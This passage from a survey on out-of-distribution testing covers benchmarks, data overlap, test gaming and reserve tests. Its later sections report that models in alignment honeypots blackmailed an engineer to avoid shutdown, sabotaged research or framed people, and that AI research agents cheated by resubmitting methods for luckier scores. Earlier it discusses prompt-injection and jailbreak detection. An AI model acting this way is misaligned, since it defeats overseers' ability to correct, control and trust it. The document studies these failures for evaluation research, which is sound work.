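Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, built shifted inputs to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Some of these prompts are requests for harmful content, some are attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules, and others contain instructions hidden in an email or document that the model has to process. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were mostly linear probes, which use a language model's internal activations to predict whether a prompt is malicious.

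A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training, the AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Testing on the official test splits that came with some of the datasets didn't reveal this gap either, since the AUC there was 0.997.

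Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. Another classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy. This shortcut resembles the hospital one, but it can't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts. Fomin also removed 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the AUC hardly changed, so he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap.

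The overall AUC combines scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, and that difference alone could lower the AUC. Accuracy on individual datasets is a useful check. For each of the six datasets with official test splits, leaving that dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it by 1.2 to 25.4 points. These figures are also approximate, because the two tests used different samples from each dataset.

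The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate source. Fomin merged two datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because they came from password-guarding games with identical system prompts, so holding out one while training on the other would have been a weak test. Fomin warns that holding out a dataset underestimates the drop in performance in real use when the datasets share a methodology. When the datasets don't resemble real traffic, the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

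The method also requires a new training run for every source. That takes minutes for a simple probe but could require far too much compute for a large model. Each run produces a different classifier, so the final one, trained on all the sources, still needs its own test on outside data.

The result for a single source can also depend heavily on the language model. InjecAgent, for example, is a dataset of attacks on models that use tools. Without having trained on it, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

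### Selecting inputs that defeat a reference model

Random photographs are an inefficient way to find failures when a model is usually right. Hendrycks and colleagues instead built ImageNet-A by keeping only photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong.

The researchers chose 200 ImageNet categories that are easy to tell apart and downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with the right names. They then ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either classifier labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They also limited each type of confusion, such as mistaking a lynx for a Persian cat, to 15 appearances. Finally, people picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the categories.

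For dragonflies, the process began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with classifiers left 8,925, the limit on confusions cut these to 1,452, and people chose 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

A score on such a set is weak evidence of how often a model fails in use. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, but ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same categories. The score is low because the set was selected for hard cases, so it doesn't imply that the model would misclassify 98% of dragonfly photographs in general.

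The selection also puts the reference model at a disadvantage. Call the reference model *f* and another model *g*. If the selection keeps exactly the inputs that *f* gets wrong, then the accuracy of *g* on the selected set is

$$\Pr[\,g\text{ right}\mid f\text{ wrong}\,]$$

Suppose models *f* and *g* are each right on 90% of the original pool and make their mistakes independently. If the tester selects only the inputs that *f* gets wrong, *f* scores 0% on the selected set by construction, while *g* scores 90%, although the two models are equally good. If the tester selects with *g* instead, the scores swap.

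In practice, other models share many of ResNet-50's weaknesses, so their scores on ImageNet-A also fall. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored around 2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, scored 1.77%. The best vision transformer tested, which processes images very differently, reached 28.2%. Its lead may come partly from better recognition and partly from making different mistakes from ResNet-50, but the ImageNet-A score can't separate the two.

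A tester can reduce the bias by using several unrelated reference models to select inputs, and by leaving those models and their close relatives out of any ranking. When the tester wants to find faults to fix in one model, the bias doesn't matter, and that model is the right one to use.

### New prompts, formats and settings

For a chatbot, a natural shift can come from a change in who uses it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the prompts by date, type of user and place, then made 192 pairs, each with training prompts from one group and test prompts from a different group. They trained 81 models on the shifted data, starting from three open base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

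For each pairing, they also trained a comparison model on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answer.

| What changed | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. The paper calls the average loss rate of 73% a performance drop, but this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a model can lose nearly every comparison by giving slightly worse answers each time.

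Some of the difference between rows probably comes from the design. In the time tests, the comparison model trained on everything up to the test month, including the period the shifted model had learned from, so the two had more in common. In the user-group tests, the comparison model may have had an unusual advantage. Seegmiller and Preum kept its training prompts separate from the test prompts, but they noticed that heavy users repeat templates, so it could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Real prompts also need to be read before use. The researchers restricted the data to English, yet one of their published examples from Paris is in French.

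Changing the wording of a prompt is a synthetic shift that takes little effort to make. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether prompts were malicious, using four versions of the instructions. The share of hidden attacks it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, so a tester who used only one version could have reported a very different detection rate depending on which one they chose. False alarms rose too, from 1.4% to 18.9%, so part of the change came from the model calling more prompts malicious in general. The version that caught the most attacks told the model to act as a security analyst. With it, the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

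Testers can also change the setting. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests in Fomin's data but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in material such as emails and documents. The prompts also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. A tester could measure that effect by putting the same malicious request first in the user's message and then in a document the model has to summarize. This approach also suits safety-trained models if the tester first decides what the model should do in each setting. A model that should refuse a request from a user may only need to ignore it in a document.

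*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take both images and text. Its inputs come from photographs of everyday scenes and streets with labelled objects, and were selected with two reference models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a caption fits an image. A pair of image and object counted as OOD for a reference model if that model gave the labelled object a low score or ranked another object above it. About 18,000 test items come from pairs that both models flagged and 22,000 from pairs that only one did. The test includes questions about whether the image contains the object and whether it does *not* contain it, so that a model can't score well by always saying yes.

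Most of the ten models tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on the harder group than on ordinary pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 26% lower. None of these models is among today's strongest.

It is less clear that the items are out of distribution. Lin and colleagues can't inspect the training data of closed models, so for those they treat the drop in performance as evidence that the items are. But performance would also drop if the items were simply hard. A small bicycle half hidden behind a car is difficult to spot even for a model that has seen thousands of such scenes. Selecting items with CLIP may also disadvantage models that process images with a CLIP component, just as ImageNet-A disadvantages ResNet-50.

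### Checking that the right answer survives

A shifted input is useful for scoring only if the tester knows the right answer. A severe corruption, such as very dense fog, can remove the evidence for the original label, and rewording a question can change its answer. For example, "Which of these drugs is safe?" and "Which of these drugs is safe for children?" may need different answers.

The usual control is to give people the same task. They should see the altered input without the original or the model's answer, and choose from the same list of answers as the model. Other people should do the task with unaltered inputs, so that the tester can measure how much the alteration lowers human accuracy. Suppose people correctly name 98% of vehicles in clear photographs. If they name only 64% in dense fog, a classifier that scores 60% is doing almost as well as they are. If they name 95%, the same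 score shows a weakness in the classifier, because the vehicles are still recognizable.

Human accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy, because a model may use details that people miss. If people score low, the tester should look at the inputs again and decide whether the system should decline them.

The people also need to know the task. The graduate students who built ImageNet-A memorized its categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the set at about 90%. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain model scores of 2% or 28%, and 90% is a more sensible benchmark than 100%. Recht and colleagues, who built ImageNetV2, re-collected a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, in a similar way and tested people on it. People did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even among the images that models found hardest. The added difficulty of the new CIFAR-10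 images seems to be specific to the models, but the check didn't cover ImageNetV2.

Label errors are a particular danger when the tester selects inputs that a model gets wrong. Suppose 1% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 photographs are wrong, and the reference model correctly identifies what is in 95% of the photographs. It will fail on 495 of the 9,900 photographs with correct labels. It will also appear to fail on nearly all of the 100 with wrong labels, because its correct answers don't match those labels. About 17% of the roughly 595 photographs selected will therefore have wrong labels, so people have to review such a set closely. Every image in ImageNet-A was chosen by hand, whereas OODBench relies on checking samples.

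Keeping only inputs with near-unanimous labels makes the answers reliable but removes many of the hard cases the test was meant to include. In the ImageNetV2 experiment, the images that workers agreed on most were also the easiest for the models. It is better to keep the disputed inputs, record how many people agreed on each, and report accuracy at several levels of agreement.

When labels are too uncertain, a tester can instead check whether the model's answer stays the same across slightly different versions of an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set for this, ImageNet-P, with sequences of more than 30 versions of each image. When the scale of the image changed gradually, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score on this test.

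Free text raises a further problem, because a program often decides whether an answer is correct. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs with one person's judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. One program, AlignScore, reached 0.84 on short science answers but only 0.32 on news summaries. These figures are rough, since they come from a single judge and 50 pairs of answers per dataset. Still, a tester who moves from short answers to summaries could see a drop that comes partly from the scoring program. Having people mark a sample from both sets would show this.

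### Combining methods

| Method | Control over what changes | Realism | Cost | Certainty of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | High: one known change at a chosen strength | Limited by the program | Low | High when mild, lower when severe |
| New natural data | Low, unless collectors fix details such as the background | High for the place and time sampled | High: collection and fresh labels | Depends on the labellers and how far they agree |
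| Holding out a source | Low: sources differ in many ways | As good as the existing datasets | Little new data, but one training run per source | Same as the existing labels, if sources follow the same rules |
| Selecting a reference model's failures | Low: selects for difficulty, not for a named change | Real inputs in an unrealistic mixture | A large pool and careful review | Low until people check |
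| Changing a prompt's wording or format | High | Depends on whether users write that way | Low | High if people confirm that the meaning is the same |

The methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use at least two. A synthetic test can show how performance changes as fog thickens, and a smaller set of real foggy photographs can show whether the synthetic fog was realistic. If money is short, the real photographs should come from the place where the system will operate.

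Many researchers test only one kind of shift. Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers from 2024 onward on probes that predict whether a language model's answer is reliable. They report that 54% of the papers tested only one kind of shift, although the table in their appendix appears to show six of 13, or 46%. Another three papers tested none. No two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets, which makes their claims about robustness hard to compare.

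Their own experiments show how misleading a test on a single shift can be. They trained each probe on 1,800 examples and varied how closely the training data resembled the test data. They then scored how well each probe ranked reliable and unreliable answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and negative scores for worse than chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a method called HUQ-SATMD scored 0.58 when trained on data from the test dataset itself. It scored 0.59 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, including some for the same task, so it seemed to lose nothing under shift. When trained on just one other question-answering dataset, it scored −0.14.

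## Checking that the model has not seen or been tuned to the inputs

An OOD test can lose its novelty if the training data contained the test inputs or others much like them. It can also lose its novelty if developers tune the model to the test, either by training on material that imitates it or by keeping whichever version scores best on it. In both cases the score can rise while the model gets no better at handling other unfamiliar inputs.

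### Corruptions that are no longer new

ImageNet-C was a reasonable OOD test for networks trained only on ImageNet's uncorrupted photographs. Many newer vision models are trained on LAION, a family of datasets with hundreds of millions of captioned images or more, collected with little filtering from the web, where blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures for all four families of corruption. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on blurred photographs because its training data included similar ones.

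They made a replacement, LAION-C, with six distortions so artificial that even the web should contain few examples of them. It has 273 photographs for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Each photograph appears with every distortion at five strengths, which gives more than 130,000 images. The last two columns of the table show one large model's accuracy before and after they trained it on other photographs with the same distortions.

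| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of a similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
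| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The researchers did this extra training to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified. The results also show how much a model's score can rise once it has trained on a distortion. The researchers ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the dataset is public, so future collections of web data could include it.

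Li, Klein and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. The first is the search of LAION. The second is difficulty. On the same 16 categories, the scores of recent models level off on ImageNet-C but still vary widely on LAION-C. The third is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the average and spread of their features inside a neural network. The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

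The search shows that the old corruptions are in the training data, but not that the new ones are absent. Difficulty is the weakest evidence, because the researchers set the highest distortion strength so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. LAION-C would therefore be hard even if its distortions were common on the web. The FID is more useful because it doesn't depend on whether a model answers correctly. However, it depends on which network supplies the features, and no value marks where a dataset becomes OOD. Together, the three checks make it likely that LAION-C is the more novel of the two datasets.

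The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who classified 11,400 images in total and saw each for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people. They were far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard, and about level on the other three distortions, although people still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Since the models had probably not been trained on these distortions, this is evidence that vision models have become better at handling unfamiliar inputs, and that overlap between training and test data doesn't explain all of their progress. The models' mistakes were only weakly similar to people's, which suggests that models and people use different cues.

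LAION-C gave up some realism to get novel distortions. One of them turns the image into a mosaic, which a car's camera will never do. The benchmark can test whether a model copes with strange distortions, but it is weak evidence about accuracy in fog. If the model was trained on fog and will be used in fog, a test on fog measures what the operator cares about, but the tester can't present the result as evidence that the model handles conditions it has never seen.

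### Near-copies and familiar styles

Overlap can mean that the training data contained the test image itself, or only other images of the same kind. The difference matters for CLIP, which was known for doing well on drawings and other unusual images. Researchers had treated these images as OOD because ImageNet contains few of them.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether a version of CLIP trained on LAION had seen test images. They found that LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-copies of 0.04% of them.

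They also measured how close each test picture *t* came to its nearest neighbour in the training set *D*:

$$s(t)=\max_{x\in D}\cos\big(\phi(t),\phi(x)\big)$$

Here *φ* uses another CLIP model to turn an image into a list of features, and the cosine is close to 1 for near-identical images. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

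That difference alone doesn't show that the similar training images helped. A dog drawn in the usual way may be easier to recognize and also more likely to have a lookalike on the web. To separate these explanations, the researchers removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. They removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would typically reach about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

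A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, showed that this correction had left a lot of overlap in place. Removing training images that resemble a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals, which may teach the model to recognize objects in sketches. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. The earlier study had pruned one training set against six test sets, but at least 6.4% of the images left in it, or about 12 million, were renditions.

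They then trained CLIP on only the 57 million images that a classifier marked as natural with high confidence. The new model did much worse on renditions. The classifier was set to be right about 98% of the time, so roughly a million of those images may not have been natural, and a perfectly clean training set might have lowered the score further. Some standard test sets also needed cleaning. At least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R, which should contain only renditions, were natural.

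The two studies support different claims. Removing near-copies of the test sketches from the training data lets a tester say that the model didn't succeed by memorizing those sketches. To say that the model can recognize sketches without having learned from any, the tester has to remove all sketches from the training data.

### Distance in the model's internal representations

A tester can also measure an input's novelty by how the model represents it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did this for language models fine-tuned on harmful material from a narrow field, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. This training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, and they wanted to predict which ones.

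They ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the training prompts and 822 test prompts, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt. They averaged the activations for the training prompts, then measured each test prompt's distance from that average as one minus the cosine similarity. After the harmful training, another language model scored how "evil" each response was. Prompts closer to the average tended to draw more evil responses. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. For the original models, it was −0.07.

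The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker than −0.73, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the strongest correlation, though they found the pattern in many layers. For three of the four training datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which may explain part of the effect. Distance did not predict how the model's behaviour would change when they paraphrased a prompt or added random text to it. A measure that used the direction of the difference as well as its size predicted these changes better.

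The method's main advantage for a tester is that it needs only the fine-tuning data, which a developer usually has even when the original training data are too large to search. It can show that a supposedly broad test consists mostly of prompts close to the fine-tuning data, or mostly of distant ones where the fine-tuning has little effect. The tester can then report results at several distances.

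Inputs farther from the training data are often harder for a model, but not always. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested models that write short programs and reports that, under deliberate shifts, the problems they solved were closer to the training data than those they failed. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a counterexample using a rule that repeats at regular intervals. Some distant inputs fell at the same point in the cycle as the training inputs, so the training data already determined their answers. These inputs were farther from the training data on average than inputs whose answers the training data left open (1.16 against 0.82). A large distance shows that an input is unlike the training examples by the chosen measure, but not that a model can't work out the answer.

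### When the training data are secret

Testers of commercial models usually can't search the training data. They can still get some evidence that the inputs are new to the model, but it is weaker than the evidence from a search.

The simplest check is whether the model's training ended before the test was published. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used two models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the test scenarios. That training couldn't have included the scenarios. Developers may add newer material in later training, so the tester needs the date of the last update. Dates also can't rule out earlier material that resembles the test. The scenarios put an AI in a dramatic ethical dilemma, and the researchers suspect that the model treated them as the start of a story and behaved like the AIs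 in the science fiction it was trained on.

Testers can write their own inputs and keep them off the web. This works until they send the inputs to a commercial model, since its developer then has them too. Testers can also use highly artificial inputs like those in LAION-C, though these are less realistic.

A tester who fine-tunes a model on a known dataset can measure how far other datasets are from it. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and scored 33 other datasets by their distance from ImageNet, averaging one measure based on the images and another based on the category names. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on more distant datasets (a correlation of −0.756). The image measure alone barely predicted performance (−0.099), so comparing only the images would have missed most of the relationship. However, a dataset far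 from ImageNet may still have been in CLIP's original training data.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a domain. They trained it until its features for pictures from DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art and sketches, resembled its features for random noise. The resulting model's accuracy on clip art was 53.0%, compared with 67.0% for a copy that had the same additional training without the forgetting. Its accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%. The method takes much less computation than training a new model without the domain, but it damages other abilities, and nobody can tell how much of the 53.0% comes from knowledge the model failed to forget.

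If none of this is possible, the tester should report the overlap as unknown. A low score can't rule out overlap, because the inputs may simply be hard, as with OODBench.

### Good scores from random answers

Even when the training data contain none of the test inputs, developers can fit a model to the test. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case in VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images.

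Models often answer questions about images without using the image. If most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", a model can do well on them by always saying yes. To catch this, VQA-CP splits its questions so that the common answers to each type differ between the training and test sets. In practice, answers that were common in one set were usually rare in the other. A developer who knew this could get a high score by having the model avoid whichever answer was common in training.

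To show how well this works, the researchers wrote a program that uses neither the image nor the meaning of the question. It identifies one of 65 question types from the first few words, then picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare for that type in training. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions and 49.3% of the number questions right, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published results they list.

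They also tested methods that learn from the images. The table's "familiar" column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions they had set aside from the training data.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Familiar, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted random answers | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Same model, with its first choice always rejected | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
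| Model trained to distrust answers when the image is wrong | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Rejecting the model's first choice nearly doubles its accuracy on yes/no questions but severely reduces its accuracy on familiar ones. The last method scores 55.4% overall on the test, above the best published score of 52.0%, but almost all of its gain over the ordinary model comes from the yes/no and number questions, where guessing against the training data raises accuracy. It gains 0.2 points on the remaining questions and loses more than ten on familiar ones.

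Teney and colleagues found that most published methods relied on knowing how the makers of the VQA-CP benchmark had divided its questions. Developers also commonly used the test set to choose their settings, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set (the data normally used for such choices). To measure performance on familiar data, developers then retrained their models on another dataset with more balanced answers, which made the loss on familiar questions look smaller. For the last method in the table, it shrank from 10.5 points to 2.7.

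Their main remedy is to score the same trained model on both familiar and shifted data, without retraining. They also recommend focusing on questions that are hard to guess, and testing several kinds and degrees of shift, because a trick that exploits one reversed pattern is unlikely to work on all of them.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers can tune a model to a test without meaning to. Suppose they train 20 versions that would all be right on 70% of inputs from a new hospital, and test each on 500 images. If chance affects each result independently, the best version will score about 74% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about four points, even though nobody trained on the test or exploited a pattern in it. If the versions differ in true accuracy, the developers will also tend to choose one that suits this hospital in particular.

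Choosing between versions of a model on familiar data instead can favour those that rely on shortcuts. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes versions that did well on validation data but badly on data from the new source, probably because the shortcut also worked in the validation data, as it did for the model that relied on backgrounds.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing between versions. They compared three rules in a test suite called DomainBed:

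- **Validate on the training sources.** Set aside part of each source and choose the version with the best combined score. This assumes that the new source will resemble the old ones.
- **Leave one source out at a time.** Choose the settings that do best on average on the source left out, then retrain on all of them. This assumes that the old and new sources come from the same wider population of sources.
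- **Validate on the test source.** The researchers call this an "oracle". They allowed each method only 20 looks at the test source and don't accept the results as valid benchmark scores, because a developer in practice wouldn't have the data.

They tuned nine training methods with equal effort on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over the training examples, did about as well as the best methods designed for new domains. It also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, but that comparison is less fair because they used a larger network than much of the earlier work. The equal-effort comparison is stronger evidence, and it suggests that uneven tuning had produced some of the gains researchers had credited to new methods.

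Selecting a model by its score on the test source helps some methods more than others. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that methods with more settings can gain more, since the developer has more ways to fit them to the test. A method may therefore rank higher on such scores because it is more adjustable.

A developer who needs to choose a model version for unfamiliar inputs should use a shifted source for that choice and a different one for the final test. With data from three outside hospitals, for example, the developer could use two during development and save the third for the final test.

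### Training against an alignment test

Anthropic has described in unusual detail what happens when developers train a language model on scenarios like those in a safety test. In 2025, the company found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These scenarios were out of distribution for the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools.

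Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix the problem, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it with three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically, and trained the model to imitate them. The model's rate of unethical behaviour on the test fell only to 15%.

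They then changed the reasoning in the responses by giving the model extra instructions during generation, for example to value openness and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. The new transcripts showed the same behaviour as before but included the ethical reasons for it, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

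| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to these honeypots improved results on the honeypots much more than on a held-out automated audit, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. A tester who saw only the honeypots would wrongly conclude that 85 million tokens of such scenarios had almost solved the problem. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

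The last row of the table covers a very different dataset, in which a *user* faces the dilemma, for instance because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives careful advice. The AI is under no threat and has no tools. Training on this dataset matched the best honeypot result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best of those compared on the held-out assessment's overall measure of misbehaviour.

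The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude wrote a first response to each user, then revised it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the revision, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Without a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error.

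The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have the honeypot training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

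Other kinds of training data that differed from the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety-training conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved somewhat faster.

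The honeypot scores for the advice data also need some caution, because the researchers used the honeypots to compare many datasets. They had therefore tuned their choice of dataset to the test, even though the training examples looked nothing like it. The held-out result is better evidence that the training generalized, but it comes from an older version of Anthropic's own assessment, which covers a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover.

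### Keeping a test in reserve

The best protection against tuning is a test that nobody uses until development is over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, needed one because their developers were AI agents that could try hundreds of ideas. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The study divided its tests into three groups:

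| Role | Test | What people or agents used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Three to five benchmarks for each failure | The agents saw their scores and tried to raise them |
| Validation | One hidden benchmark for each failure | The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Reserve | Petri, in which one AI questions another over several turns in newly invented scenarios | Nobody used it to choose anything |

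The method that scored best on the development benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen with the hidden benchmark beat the untrained model in nearly all the Petri comparisons. When the agents developed a method on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, which is a good reason to use several.

In another part of the study, agents used Petri as a development test, relying on its scores to guide their work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, their best version scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Because the 65% is the best of many attempts guided by Petri scores, it is weaker evidence of robustness than the earlier Petri results.

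A team can apply the same design to its own model as follows.

1. **Choose the reserve before development starts.** It should test the same weakness as the development tests, using different material. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because someone told it to have different problems, so a fix for one needn't fix the other. The new material can be a different scenario, subject or format. Where they had no suitable second benchmark, they split one in two, which makes for a weaker test because the halves share a source.
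2. **Keep it out of the developers' reach.** In the study, the hidden data belonged to a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. A separate program tested each model and returned only overall scores. For the reserve, even those should stay hidden until the end.
3. **Check for overlap.** Search the training data for near-copies and for other material of the same kind. Include data that developers generated themselves, since synthetic scenarios can imitate a test closely without copying it. If a search is impossible, record the date of the model's last training and the date when anyone first published the test.
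4. **Count the attempts.** Of the study's 1,601 proposed methods, a monitor caught cheating in 39. In 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. People can do the same by rerunning a test until it passes, so a log should record every run.
5. **Freeze the model and the pass threshold, then run the reserve once.** Score the same frozen model on familiar tasks as well, with enough examples to notice a loss. The study's check on general ability used 200 prompts to test how well models followed instructions. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by as much as 12 points, and every method still passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.
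6. **Replace the reserve after acting on its result.** If the model fails and the developers change it in response, the old reserve becomes a validation test. The next version needs a new one, so it helps to prepare several at the start.

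## Scoring the results and comparing models

A tester comparing several models on shifted inputs usually wants one score for each. Different reasonable ways of calculating that score can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Corruption error

On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does), and dividing puts them on a common scale. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error rate of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

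$$\text{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types of corruption, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds, by first subtracting each network's error rate on clean images:

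$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

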